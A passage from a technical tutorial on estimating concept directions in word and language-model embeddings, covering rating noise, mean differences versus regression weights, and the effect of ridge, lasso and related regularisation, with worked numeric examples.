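| FIT+SW | 0.53 | 0.52 | 177 |
| FIT+SD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 90 |
| FIT+S | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.7 |

Ranking words by frequency gave an accuracy of 0.58, and random scores gave 0.49. Ratings alone were therefore nearly useless in this experiment, and ratings combined with seeds did best.

The squared errors are less impressive than the contrast in the table suggests, because the ratings have variance 1, so predicting the average for every word would give an error of about 1. FIT+S does better than that with GloVe (0.7) but worse with BERT (2.0) and RoBERTa (1.9). The error for SEED is puzzling because Erk and Apidianaki describe converting seed scores to ratings with a regression on the training words, and a regression with a single predictor shouldn't normally do much worse than 1.

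#### Why did ratings alone fail?

Erk and Apidianaki suspected that the embedding space offers too many ways to fit a few dozen ratings. To check, they ran FIT on all the ratings for each property and got a perfect fit every time. The same happened after they scrambled the ratings among the words. Both results are expected from the number of equations and unknowns.

But too many solutions can't be the whole explanation. Erk and Apidianaki also tested the models on formality, with 1,274 rated words, and complexity, with 1,160. Training on four fifths of them gives about three words per GloVe dimension, enough for least squares to have a single solution. FIT still reached only 0.53 for formality and 0.59 for complexity, below the seeds (0.73 and 0.74) and word frequency (0.63 and 0.65).

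The loss may be part of the problem. As printed, J_f is exactly zero when f, k and b are all zero, whatever the ratings. Requiring f to have some length would not fix this for the small datasets, because a vector perpendicular to all 40 training embeddings, with k = b = 0, also gives zero loss. The seed term in FIT+SD doesn't fix it either, because a very short copy of the seed direction has a loss close to zero. Fixing k at 1 would turn J_f into ordinary least squares and remove these solutions. Erk and Apidianaki don't explain how their fitting avoids them. They also didn't run ridge regression, the obvious alternative when dimensions outnumber examples, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a few dozen ratings are too few or whether FIT uses them badly.

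A later study suggests the second. Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025), in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, fitted directions to the same ratings without seeds, using a ranking loss. For each sampled pair in which the raters placed word b above word a, the loss is max(0, m − f·x_b + f·x_a), which is zero when b's score exceeds a's by at least the margin m. Setting f to zero no longer helps, because every pair then has a loss of m. The loss uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5.

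This seedless method correctly ordered 70.3% of pairs of held-out words, compared with 70.1% for ratings and seeds combined and 62.9% for seeds alone. There were still far more dimensions than words, so many directions would have satisfied the ranking loss perfectly on the training data, but the method found useful ones.

#### How much do ratings add?

In the same study, using ratings with seeds gave an extended rank accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 63.1% for seeds alone, a gain of 14.8 points. On held-out pairs alone, the gain was smaller, at 7.2 points.

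Extended rank accuracy favours any model that closely fits its training words. With 10 test words and 40 training words, about 90% of the scored pairs include a training word. Suppose a model reproduces the training ratings exactly but has no information about the test words and gives them all a middling score. It would still order a test word and a training word correctly about 75% of the time, because it fails only when the training word's rating lies between the test word's true rating and the middle. Its overall score would be about 72%. A seed direction doesn't have this advantage because it doesn't use the training ratings.

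This affects the experiment's best-known result, Erk and Apidianaki's finding that ratings help most where seeds fail. In the fifth of cases where SEED did worst, FIT+S improved accuracy by 27.3 points on average, compared with 1.7 points in the fifth where SEED did best. For example, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 for the cost of living in US states but stayed at 0.87 for the gender of first names. A poor direction does have more room to improve. But if the model fits its training words closely, accuracy can rise from chance to about 72% without any information about the new words, so most of the 27 points could come from how accuracy is measured. The squared error of 0.7 and the held-out pairs in the later study show that ratings do add information, though probably much less than 27 points' worth.

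### Noise in ratings and judged scores

Noise in the scores limits how well a direction can correlate with them. Each score is usually an average over several raters, which we can treat as a true value plus noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in the averaged scores that comes from the true values. Even a direction that predicted the true values perfectly would correlate with the averaged scores only at the square root of their reliability.

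If any two raters correlate at r, the average of m raters has reliability mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). With r = 0.4, a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, which gives a ceiling of 0.63. The ceiling rises to 0.88 with five raters and 0.97 with 25.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between human ratings of 301 words on 28 features and the words' projections in language-model embeddings. It calls this a strong correspondence given how noisy such ratings are, but that depends on how reliable the ratings are. If their reliability were 0.5, the ceiling on the correlation would be 0.71, so 0.7 would be nearly perfect. At a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling would be 0.95, and a correlation of 0.7 would leave much of the reliable variation in the ratings unexplained.

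Random noise in the scores makes a least-squares direction less precise but doesn't bias it. If the raters judge something other than the intended property, the direction will reflect what they judged, and adding raters won't fix this.

Neu and colleagues discuss two ratings of English verbs. The first was how far a verb describes something done actively or intentionally. Verbs like "sneeze" and "snore" got low ratings, although their subjects are nearly always living beings, and Neu and colleagues argue that grammar is sensitive to this broader kind of animacy. The second was whether a verb describes an event with a defined completion. In a separate dataset whose raters saw verbs in sentences, 39% of verbs received different answers in different contexts, so there may be no right answer for a verb on its own. Seed directions predicted the verbs' grammatical behaviour better than the ratings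 did, but the researchers had picked the seed words for that purpose.

Researchers increasingly use a language model to assign the labels. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as garlic and irony, to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked it whether it detected an injected thought. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each reply reported one, and each concept's score was the share of its 100 trials judged positive. Ridge regression on the 5,376-dimensional concept vectors explained 44% of the variance in these scores in cross-validation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.67.

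Averaging over 100 trials keeps the standard error to at most 5 percentage points if the trials are independent, but it doesn't reduce consistent errors by the judge. In this study, the judge had to answer "no" whenever a reply was incoherent or repetitive. A concept could therefore score low because Gemma reported nothing unusual or because the injected vector garbled its replies, and a direction fitted to the scores may reflect both.

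### Splitting graded scores into two groups

Researchers often turn graded scores into labels, for instance by splitting them at the median, so they can compute a mean difference or train a classifier. This discards the differences between scores that receive the same label. A normally distributed score has a correlation of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with its own median split. If each coordinate of the embedding depends linearly and weakly on such a score, the split therefore cuts every coordinate's correlation with the score to about 80% of its original value. Precision depends on the square of the correlation, so the split keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information, and 1,000 split scores give about as much precision as 640 graded ones.

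Under the same assumptions, comparing the top and bottom thirds and discarding the middle keeps about 79%, while comparing the top tenth with everyone else keeps only 34%. Noise in the scores also puts some examples in the wrong group. If scores and noise are both normal, a median split misplaces about 10% of examples when reliability is 0.9 and 25% when it is 0.5.

Under these assumptions, the mean difference between the two halves points the same way, on average, as the covariance vector c, but it is noisier. For the four animals, c = (2.5, 3.5) is only about 1 degree from (3, 4). Because c is the natural counterpart of the mean difference for graded scores, researchers with such scores can use it instead of splitting them.

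Splitting scores into two groups loses less information when they already form two clusters. The detection rates in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* roughly fit this pattern, with 63 concepts at exactly 0% and 55 at 90% or more. The researchers split the concepts at 32%, with 242 above the line and 258 below, and computed the mean difference between the groups. A classifier based on Fisher's discriminant then sorted held-out concepts with 75.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. This accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had chosen 32% as the split that made the groups easiest for that classifier to separate.

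## Why do mean differences and regression weights point in different directions?

A mean difference estimates how embeddings change with a concept. Regression weights combine an embedding's coordinates to predict the concept with as little error as possible, which can involve subtracting variation unrelated to the concept. This subtraction tilts the weights away from the mean difference, and collecting more data doesn't remove the tilt.

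The standard account comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the pattern, which follows changes in a mental state, from the filter, which best predicts that state. A surgeon who needs to know where in the brain a function originates needs the pattern, while a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs the filter because it only has to recognise the patient's mental state. Researchers often read filters as if they were patterns, a mistake that could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place. The same algebra applies to embeddings, with coordinates in place of electrodes.

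### Deriving the pattern and the filter

Write each embedding as

x = x̄ + a(y − ȳ) + e,

where a is the displacement when the label or score y rises by 1, and e is everything else that varies, with an average of zero. Assume that e is uncorrelated with y. Multiplying x − x̄ by y − ȳ and averaging over the examples then removes e and leaves Cov(x, y) = a Var(y), so the pattern is

a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y).

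Here Cov(x, y) is the vector c from the least-squares formula. Each entry of a is the slope of a separate regression that predicts one coordinate of x from the concept. If the two groups are labelled 1 and 0, and a share π of the examples is in the first group, then Cov(x, y) = π(1 − π)Δ and Var(y) = π(1 − π), so a = Δ. Other labels, such as 1 and −1, give a multiple of Δ.

The filter is the least-squares solution itself:

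w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y).

Multiplying by Σ undoes the inverse and returns the pattern, up to scale: Σw = Cov(x, y) = Var(y)a.

Fisher's discriminant, W⁻¹Δ, lies along the same line as this filter. The total covariance matrix is the within-group matrix plus a term for the gap between the means, Σ = W + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, so

ΣW⁻¹Δ = Δ + π(1 − π)(ΔᵀW⁻¹Δ)Δ,

which is a multiple of Δ. For the four animals, W⁻¹Δ = (6, 2), and multiplying by Σ gives (22.5, 30), exactly 7.5 times the mean difference (3, 4).

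Multiplying by the embedding covariance matrix Σ also converts the weights w of any linear probe into a pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that each set of weights has a unique matching pattern, Σw divided by the variance of the probe's scores. This pattern describes how the embeddings vary with the scores, which for least squares is proportional to how they vary with the concept. For other probes, if the probe predicts the concept badly, the pattern partly describes whatever else affects the scores.

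The conversion works even when the weights are arbitrary. Many weight vectors fit the size ratings of the cat and the horse perfectly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). The covariance matrix of the two embeddings has a 1 in every entry, so it turns each of these vectors into (1, 1), the direction from the cat to the horse. All perfect fits share this pattern because their scores equal the ratings. With only two animals, the pattern is a poor estimate of size in general.

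### When the two coincide

If embeddings vary equally in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then changes only a vector's length, so the pattern and filter point in the same direction for every concept. For a single concept, they also do so if Δ is an eigenvector of Σ, because ΣΔ = kΔ implies Σ⁻¹Δ = Δ/k.

Fisher's direction can differ from the mean difference even when the coordinates are uncorrelated within each group, if their variances are unequal. Within the small and large groups, the animals' two coordinates have zero covariance but variances of 0.5 and 2, and Fisher's direction is 35 degrees from the mean difference.

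We can treat a as the effect of the concept only if we also assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the sample. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the derivation to network activations and notes that the assumption concerns only the examples used to estimate the direction. A balanced set of examples can satisfy the assumption even if the concept always accompanies some other property in the network's training data.

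If the true statements in a sample are longer than the false ones, the assumption fails and neither direction separates truth from length. The pattern still picks out only coordinates related to truth or length, but, as Haufe and colleagues point out, the filter can also put large weights on coordinates related to neither.

### How a coordinate with no signal improves prediction

Suppose embeddings of product reviews have two coordinates, and positive and negative reviews differ on average only in the first, so that Δ = (2, 0). Within each group, longer reviews have higher values on both coordinates, which gives

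W = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The inverse of W is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] / 0.36, so the filter W⁻¹Δ is proportional to (1, −0.8). Its cosine similarity with the pattern is 1/√1.64 = 0.78, an angle of 38.7 degrees. If the groups are equally large and normally distributed, and the boundary lies halfway between their means, the results are:

| Weights | Gap between group means | Standard deviation within groups | Correctly classified |
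|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the pattern | 2 | 1 | 84.1% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| (1, −0.8), the filter | 2 | 0.6 | 95.2% |

The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart. But we can use it to estimate how much of the first coordinate is due to length. A review that is 1 unit above average on the second coordinate is typically 0.8 units above its group's average on the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes that excess. The gap between the group averages stays at 2, while the variance within each group falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

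For example, a long negative review might lie at (1.6, 1.5), with the negative group centred on (0, 0) and the positive group on (2, 0). Both methods classify a review as positive if its score is above 1. The pattern gives this review a score of 1.6 and misclassifies it. The filter gives it 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.4 and classifies it correctly. This sort of cancelling may explain part of the 4-point advantage that Gao and colleagues found for penalised logistic regression over the mean difference.

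Someone reading the weights as a description of the data would wrongly conclude that negative reviews have higher values on the second coordinate. In a similar example by Haufe and colleagues, the filter is (1, 2), so the coordinate without any signal gets twice the weight of the informative one. This filter is 63 degrees from the mean difference. Its scores correlate at 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the informative coordinate alone.

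The filter is the mean difference with its component along each eigenvector of W divided by the variance in that direction. For the reviews, the variance is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), and the mean difference has a component of 1.41 along each. Dividing by the variances gives 0.79 along (1, 1) and 7.07 along (1, −1), so the filter lies mostly along (1, −1), the direction with less variance.

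The angle between the two directions is always below 90 degrees, because Δ·W⁻¹Δ is positive whenever the means differ. The same group therefore has the higher mean score along both directions. But the angle can get close to 90 degrees. It can reach 79 degrees if the within-group variance is 100 times larger in the noisiest direction than in the quietest.

Fel and colleagues describe the same trade-off without mentioning noise. For a direction v of length 1, let G = v·Δ be the gap between the group means and V the total variance along v. With groups of equal size, the share of the label's variance that v predicts is

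R² = G² / (4V).

The filter maximises R², while the mean difference maximises G, or equivalently R² × V, so it favours directions in which embeddings vary a lot. In the example, the filter predicts 74% of the label's variance and the pattern 50%, but the total variance is 0.83 along the filter and 2 along the pattern. As V is given still more weight, the maximising direction approaches the first principal component of the embeddings, which may be unrelated to the concept.

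Sparse autoencoders, trained to break activations into many separate features, contain both kinds of direction. The encoder's weights for a feature act as a filter that measures how strongly the feature is present. The decoder's vector for that feature acts as a pattern, adding the feature back into the activation. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify its direction.

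### The effect of units

The angle between the two directions also depends on the scale of each coordinate, as it did when we halved one of the animals' coordinates. If we divide the second coordinate of every review by 10, the mean difference stays at (2, 0), but the filter becomes (1, −8), 83 degrees away. If we multiply it by 10 instead, the filter becomes (1, −0.08), less than 5 degrees away. The filter classifies 95.2% of the reviews correctly in all three versions. A large angle therefore doesn't show that the regression has found a different concept.

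Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove the general rule for logistic regression without a penalty. For example, multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 multiplies its pattern entry by 1,000 and divides its filter entry by 1,000. To convert a mean difference back to the original scale after standardising the embeddings, we therefore multiply each entry by that coordinate's standard deviation, whereas we divide probe weights by it.

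### Tests against a known direction

To check which vector recovers a pattern, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels on a square grid. The signal appeared in two patches of the grid, and a stronger distractor overlapped one of them. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% random noise. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and correlated the estimated vectors with the true pattern:

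| Vector | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression weights, two kinds of penalty | 0.65 and 0.76 |
| Any of these weights after conversion to a pattern | 0.96–0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |

Correlation did worse than covariance because it divides by each channel's standard deviation, which shrinks the values in the patch where the distractor was strong. The classifiers also put large weights on a patch that contained only the distractor. Those weights recurred across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test despite being misleading.

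The simulated data followed the linear model that the derivation assumes, so the success of the patterns mostly confirms the algebra. Real EEG recordings from a resting person offer some outside support. A physical model can predict how activity at one place in the brain spreads across electrodes on the scalp. The predictions for the best single source had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters.

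Embeddings have no such physics, but in image networks researchers can insert the concept themselves. Pahde and colleagues used three datasets:

- They stamped a time onto 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs.
- They brightened 20% of the X-rays in one age group of a collection of children's hands.
- They generated artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape.

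The experiments used three standard image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, trained on each dataset. The true concept direction for an image was defined as its activation with the concept minus its activation without it. For the birds, the defining part was replaced with a random alternative. Each candidate vector was compared with these differences by cosine similarity, averaged over all images.

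The mean difference was closer to the true directions than the weights of a support vector machine were in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, even though the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The other two networks and three other kinds of regression showed the same trends. Rescaling the features before training, which researchers often skip, brought the classifier weights closer to the true directions, but the mean difference was still closer.

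The alignment measure suits the mean difference by design, because if images with and without the concept are otherwise comparable, the mean difference estimates the average of the changes that define the true directions. The experiment still shows that the gap between pattern and filter is large enough to matter in real networks, which does not follow from the algebra alone.

The gap also affected how well the classifiers could be corrected. Pahde and colleagues retrained them with a penalty on how strongly their output depended on movement along the concept vector, to stop them from using the inserted timestamp as a shortcut. When every test image had a timestamp, the uncorrected VGG16 was right 28% of the time. Correction with the support vector machine's direction raised this to 36%, and correction with the mean difference raised it to 69%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from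 82% to 80%. But for ResNet18 on the X-rays, the mean difference did worse than logistic regression weights, with 67% accuracy compared to 74%.

A known direction is rarely available in a language model, because few properties of a text can be changed on their own. Turning "Paris is in France" into "Paris is in Japan" changes the country as well as the truth of the sentence. Describing a less dangerous wolf requires a different word or added context, and either would also alter the embedding for reasons unrelated to danger. Even careful editing doesn't guarantee a better reference direction, as Ribeiro and colleagues found with their single-fault programs.

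### How far apart are they in language models?

Researchers can measure how much the two methods disagree even without a known direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) measures this for honesty and compassion in two language models, using 50 training scenarios per trait. In the honesty instructions, the researchers told the model that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, then told it either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. For compassion, the model gave compassionate and dismissive replies to emotionally difficult messages. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and compared the mean difference with logistic regression weights at every layer.

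| Trait | Model | Cosine similarity, averaged over layers | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 | 8° |
| Compassion | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 | 11° |
| Honesty | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 20° |
| Honesty | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 | 37° |

The choice of method hardly matters for compassion. For honesty in Qwen, the cosine is close to the 0.78 in the review example. In that example, the filter made less than a third as many errors as the pattern, so the two directions can have a fairly high cosine and still differ greatly in accuracy.

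The mean difference and the regression weights could agree this closely even if activations varied more in some directions than in others. With 50 scenarios and thousands of dimensions, the data contain little of the unrelated variation that the regression could learn to cancel. The regression also included a penalty, and a strong enough penalty pulls the weights towards the mean difference. The same comparison with thousands of examples and a weaker penalty might well produce larger angles.

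Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower figure for Qwen to greater overlap between its honest and dishonest activations. They argue that when groups overlap, logistic regression rotates its boundary to classify more examples correctly, so it may be preferable in these harder cases.

Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though the advice is sound for classification. In the review example, the filter is 38.7 degrees from the pattern however far apart the groups are, because scaling Δ scales W⁻¹Δ without changing its direction. If W were isotropic, the two directions would coincide even for groups that overlapped almost completely. Correlated noise causes the tilt, and overlap determines how many errors the tilt can correct. In small samples, overlap can also affect the direction, since logistic regression gives more weight to examples near the boundary. One exception among four cases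 is too little evidence to separate these effects.

The weights can also classify better without being a better description of honesty or a better vector to add to the model's activations. In the review example, adding the filter to an embedding would lower its second coordinate, which is unrelated to sentiment. Two of the steering methods that Herbster and colleagues propose use the logistic regression direction twice, first to decide whether an activation needs correcting and then to move it. According to the derivation, the filter is better suited to the first step and the pattern to the second.

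Another advantage of the mean difference is that it doesn't require an estimate of Σ⁻¹. This probably helps explain why mean differences from separate halves of the data mostly agreed better than logistic regression weights did in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026).

Even for pure prediction, the filter beats the pattern only if the noise keeps a similar structure. Suppose new reviews come from another website, where the within-group correlation between the two coordinates is 0 instead of 0.8. The old filter then adds noise instead of cancelling it, and its accuracy falls from 95.2% to 78.3%. At a correlation of −0.8, it falls to 72.1%. The pattern's accuracy is 84.1% at every correlation, and the old filter beats it only when the correlation is above 0.4.

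Haufe and colleagues suggest a way to combine the strengths of mean differences and regression weights when the signal stays the same but the noise changes. Their method estimates the pattern from the original labelled data, computes a new covariance matrix Σ from the new data, and multiplies the pattern by the inverse of Σ. Computing Σ needs no labels because it covers all embeddings regardless of group. For the reviews with uncorrelated coordinates, this method gives (1, 0) and restores the accuracy to 84.1%, the highest any linear classifier could reach on those reviews.

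## What does regularisation do to the fitted direction?

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to a regression's objective. Researchers mostly use it to get a usable answer when there are more dimensions than examples, but it also changes the fitted vector's direction. As the penalty grows, the vector turns from the filter, which best predicts the concept, towards the pattern, which for two groups is the mean difference. The angle between a probe and a mean difference therefore depends partly on the penalty's strength, which is easy to leave at a software default.

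### Ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the ridge penalty λ sets the cost of a long weight vector. The constant b carries no penalty. The solution is

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c,

where I is the identity matrix and c = Cov(x, y). The only change from least squares is that λ is added to each variance on the diagonal of Σ, as if every coordinate contained extra, uncorrelated noise. For any λ above zero the matrix has an inverse, however few examples there are. (Some software sums the squared errors instead of averaging them. Its penalty α then corresponds to λ = α/n, so the same α is a weaker penalty in a larger dataset.)

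To see which parts of w shrink most, write v₁, v₂, … for the principal components of the embeddings and d₁, d₂, … for the variances along them. Then

w = Σⱼ [(vⱼ·c) / (dⱼ + λ)] vⱼ.

Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight on component j by dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ), where dⱼ is the component's variance. This leaves the weight almost unchanged when dⱼ is far above λ and shrinks it almost to zero when dⱼ is far below λ. Least squares is also least reliable on the low-variance components, because the sampling variance of its weight on component j is roughly σ²/(n dⱼ), where n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the prediction errors.

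In the product-review example, the total covariance matrix is Σ = [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and c points along (1, 0). The principal components have variances 2.44 and 0.56. With λ = 1, ridge keeps 71% of the weight on the first and 36% of the weight on the second. The fitted direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8), so the penalty gradually removes the second coordinate, which the filter uses to cancel the effect of review length:

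| λ | Fitted weights | Angle from the pattern | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.368, −0.294) | 38.7° | 95.2% |
| 1 | (0.187, −0.075) | 21.8° | 91.7% |
| 3 | (0.103, −0.021) | 11.3° | 88.1% |
| 9 | (0.046, −0.004) | 4.6° | 85.7% |
| very large | close to (0, 0) | close to 0° | 84.1% |

The accuracies assume that we know Σ and c exactly. The penalty then has no noise to suppress, and it only makes prediction worse.

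### The two limits

As λ approaches zero, ridge approaches least squares if Σ has an inverse. If dimensions outnumber examples, ridge approaches the shortest of the many weight vectors that fit the data exactly. For the ratings of the cat and the horse, that vector is (0.5, 0.5), which predicts a size of 6 for the elephant. This prediction depends on the penalty, because other vectors fit the ratings exactly but predict different sizes for the elephant.

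When λ is very large, λI dominates Σ, so (Σ + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and w is close to c/λ. The weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches that of c. With two groups, c = π(1 − π)Δ, so c has the same direction as the mean difference Δ. The angle between w and c never increases as λ increases.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive the same limit for image networks, for groups of equal size. They need equal groups because their regression has no constant b. Without a constant, and without centring the embeddings first, the limit is (n₊μ₊ − n₋μ₋)/n, where n₊ and n₋ are the group sizes. This is a multiple of the mean difference only if the groups are equally large. With an unpenalised constant, the limit is a multiple of the mean difference for any group sizes. On synthetic data with two normally distributed groups, Schnoor and colleagues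 confirmed that the error rate of ridge regression approaches that of the mean difference as λ grows.

Here, λ is "large" if it is large compared with the greatest variance in any direction. In embeddings whose variances differ by factors of thousands, many values of λ are large for some components and small for others. Ridge then treats the high-variance components almost as least squares would, cancelling the nuisance variation along them, and the low-variance components almost as the mean difference would. This can be a sensible compromise, but the resulting vector is neither the pattern nor the filter.

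Multiplying by Σ recovers the pattern exactly from least squares weights, but not from ridge weights. For the reviews with λ = 3, it gives (7.36, 2.4), which is 18 degrees from the pattern, on the opposite side from the filter. Multiplying the ridge weights by Σ + λI undoes the penalty and returns c, but computing c directly is simpler.

### Logistic regression

For labels, the usual objective is the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Let pᵢ be the predicted probability that example i has the property. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

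λw = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ.

The weight vector is therefore a sum of the examples, each multiplied by its prediction error. This equation gives both limits.

Under a very strong penalty, w is close to zero and the model predicts a probability close to π, the share of positive examples, for every example. The right-hand side becomes the average of (yᵢ − π)xᵢ, which is Cov(x, y), so the direction is again the mean difference.

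As the penalty weakens, the weights approach the ordinary logistic solution if no linear boundary can separate the groups. If one can, the weight vector grows longer and the prediction errors shrink towards zero, fastest for examples far from the boundary. The examples nearest the boundary therefore come to dominate the sum, and the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which a support vector machine finds when it allows no errors. For the four animals, the direction turns 8 degrees, from (0.60, 0.80) under a strong penalty to (0.71, 0.71) under a weak one.

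The training data for a probe on a language model is usually linearly separable. Gao and colleagues tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found a boundary with no training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations. A weakly penalised probe on separable data is close to a maximum-margin classifier, so its direction can depend heavily on a few borderline examples.

### Standardising the embeddings

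Rescaling a coordinate affects the accuracy of a penalised regression but not an unpenalised one, because a coordinate with larger values needs a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller penalty. If we divide the second coordinate of every review by 10 and keep λ = 1, accuracy falls from 91.7% to 84.3%, because that coordinate now needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect. If we multiply it by 10 instead, accuracy rises to 95.2%, which is close to the accuracy without a penalty.

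Standardising each coordinate to variance 1 prevents arbitrary units from determining which coordinates are penalised least. Gao and colleagues standardise so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the choice of λ. In the original units, this replaces the penalty λΣⱼwⱼ² with λΣⱼsⱼ²wⱼ², where sⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j. However, standardising also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, including any that contain mostly noise.

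Standardising the embeddings also changes the strong-penalty limit. After we divide the weights by the standard deviations to return to the original space, the limit becomes c with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance. For the four animals, this vector is proportional to (3/2.75, 4/6) = (1.09, 0.67), which is 22 degrees from the mean difference. A heavily penalised probe on standardised embeddings is therefore not a substitute for the mean difference.

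### Alternatives to ridge

The lasso replaces the squared length of w with the sum of the absolute weights, Σⱼ|wⱼ|. This sets many weights to exactly zero, so the direction uses only some coordinates. Which ones it uses depends on the axes. In the review example, a lasso penalty of 0.3 drops the second coordinate and returns (1, 0), which is the pattern. If we first rotate the embedding space by 45 degrees, which changes no distance or angle between embeddings, the lasso returns the filter for every penalty that doesn't set all the weights to zero. The ridge direction simply rotates with the space. The lasso makes sense when individual coordinates are meaningful, as the features of a sparse autoencoder often are. People can seldom interpret a single coordinate of an ordinary embedding, so there is little reason to favour directions that use few of them.

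Principal component regression runs least squares on only the k components with the most variance. It deletes the low-variance components, whereas ridge shrinks them gradually. It chooses the components without using the labels, so it can discard the ones that carry information about the concept. With one component, the direction for the reviews is (0.87, 0.48). It is 29 degrees from the pattern, on the opposite side from the filter, and classifies only 75.0% of reviews correctly. With both components, the result is ordinary least squares.

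Partial least squares uses the labels to choose its components. The first component is the unit vector whose scores have the greatest covariance with y, which is c/‖c‖, so for two groups, one component gives the mean-difference direction. With k components, the method finds the best least-squares fit among linear combinations of c, Σc, Σ²c, …, Σᵏ⁻¹c, and with enough components it reaches the filter. The number of components controls the amount of regularisation, as λ does, but can only change in whole steps.

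Covariance shrinkage aims to reduce error in the estimate of Σ by replacing it with (1 − α)Σ + ατI, where τ is the average variance of the coordinates and α lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying c by the inverse of this matrix gives the same direction as ridge with λ = ατ/(1 − α). For the reviews, τ = 1.5, so α = 2/3 corresponds to λ = 3. Shrinking the within-group matrix W in Fisher's discriminant with the same α also gives this direction, as long as we add the same multiple of I. In practice, the methods differ in how people choose the amount of regularisation, since common formulas for α minimise the expected error in the covariance matrix and ignore the labels.

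| Method | Setting | Angle from the pattern | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | penalty 0.3 | 0° | 84.1% |
| Lasso after a 45° rotation | penalty 0.3 | 38.7° | 95.2% |
| Principal component regression | 1 component | 29.0° | 75.0% |
| Partial least squares | 1 component | 0° | 84.1% |
| Partial least squares | 2 components | 38.7° | 95.2% |
| Covariance shrinkage | α = 2/3 | 11.3° | 88.1% |

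### Continuum regression

Continuum regression places most of these methods in one family. It finds the unit vector v that maximises R²Vᵞ, where R² is the share of the label's variance that v predicts, V is the variance of the embeddings along v, and γ sets the trade-off between them. Setting γ = 0 gives the filter, γ = 1 gives the mean difference, and a very large γ gives the first principal component.

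Between 0 and 1, the family contains nothing that ridge doesn't. Setting the derivative to zero gives a vector proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹c with

λ = γV / (1 − γ).

For the reviews, λ = 1 corresponds to γ = 0.43 and λ = 3 to γ = 0.64. Values of γ above 1 turn the direction past the mean difference, towards the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which no positive ridge penalty can do.

Researchers have tried values of γ from 0 to 3 on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. A classifier trained on it tends to learn the background instead of the bird. At each γ, they estimated a direction for the background, then trained classifiers on embeddings from a frozen image network, adding a penalty for dependence on that direction. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled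 worst.

Accuracy was lowest at the filter end, about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Even an ordinary logistic probe's direction gave better results. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell as the direction approached the principal component. Only the nonlinear classifier improved on the mean difference, by about 1.5 points near γ = 1.5.

This is probably because the filter lies mostly along coordinates that vary little, so a classifier penalised for using them can still predict the background from coordinates that vary a lot. Estimation error may also contribute, because the filter, unlike the mean difference, requires inverting an estimated covariance matrix. The experiment covers only one dataset and one use of a direction, and in that use predictive accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a direction.

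### Choosing λ

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts and, for each candidate λ, leave out each part in turn, fit the regression on the rest, and test it on the part left out. They then keep the λ with the best average result. Using a single validation set instead takes less computation.

This selects for prediction, and the λ that predicts best depends on the amount of data. Take one principal component whose true weight is β. The ridge estimate of that weight has the smallest expected squared error at

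λ = σ² / (nβ²),

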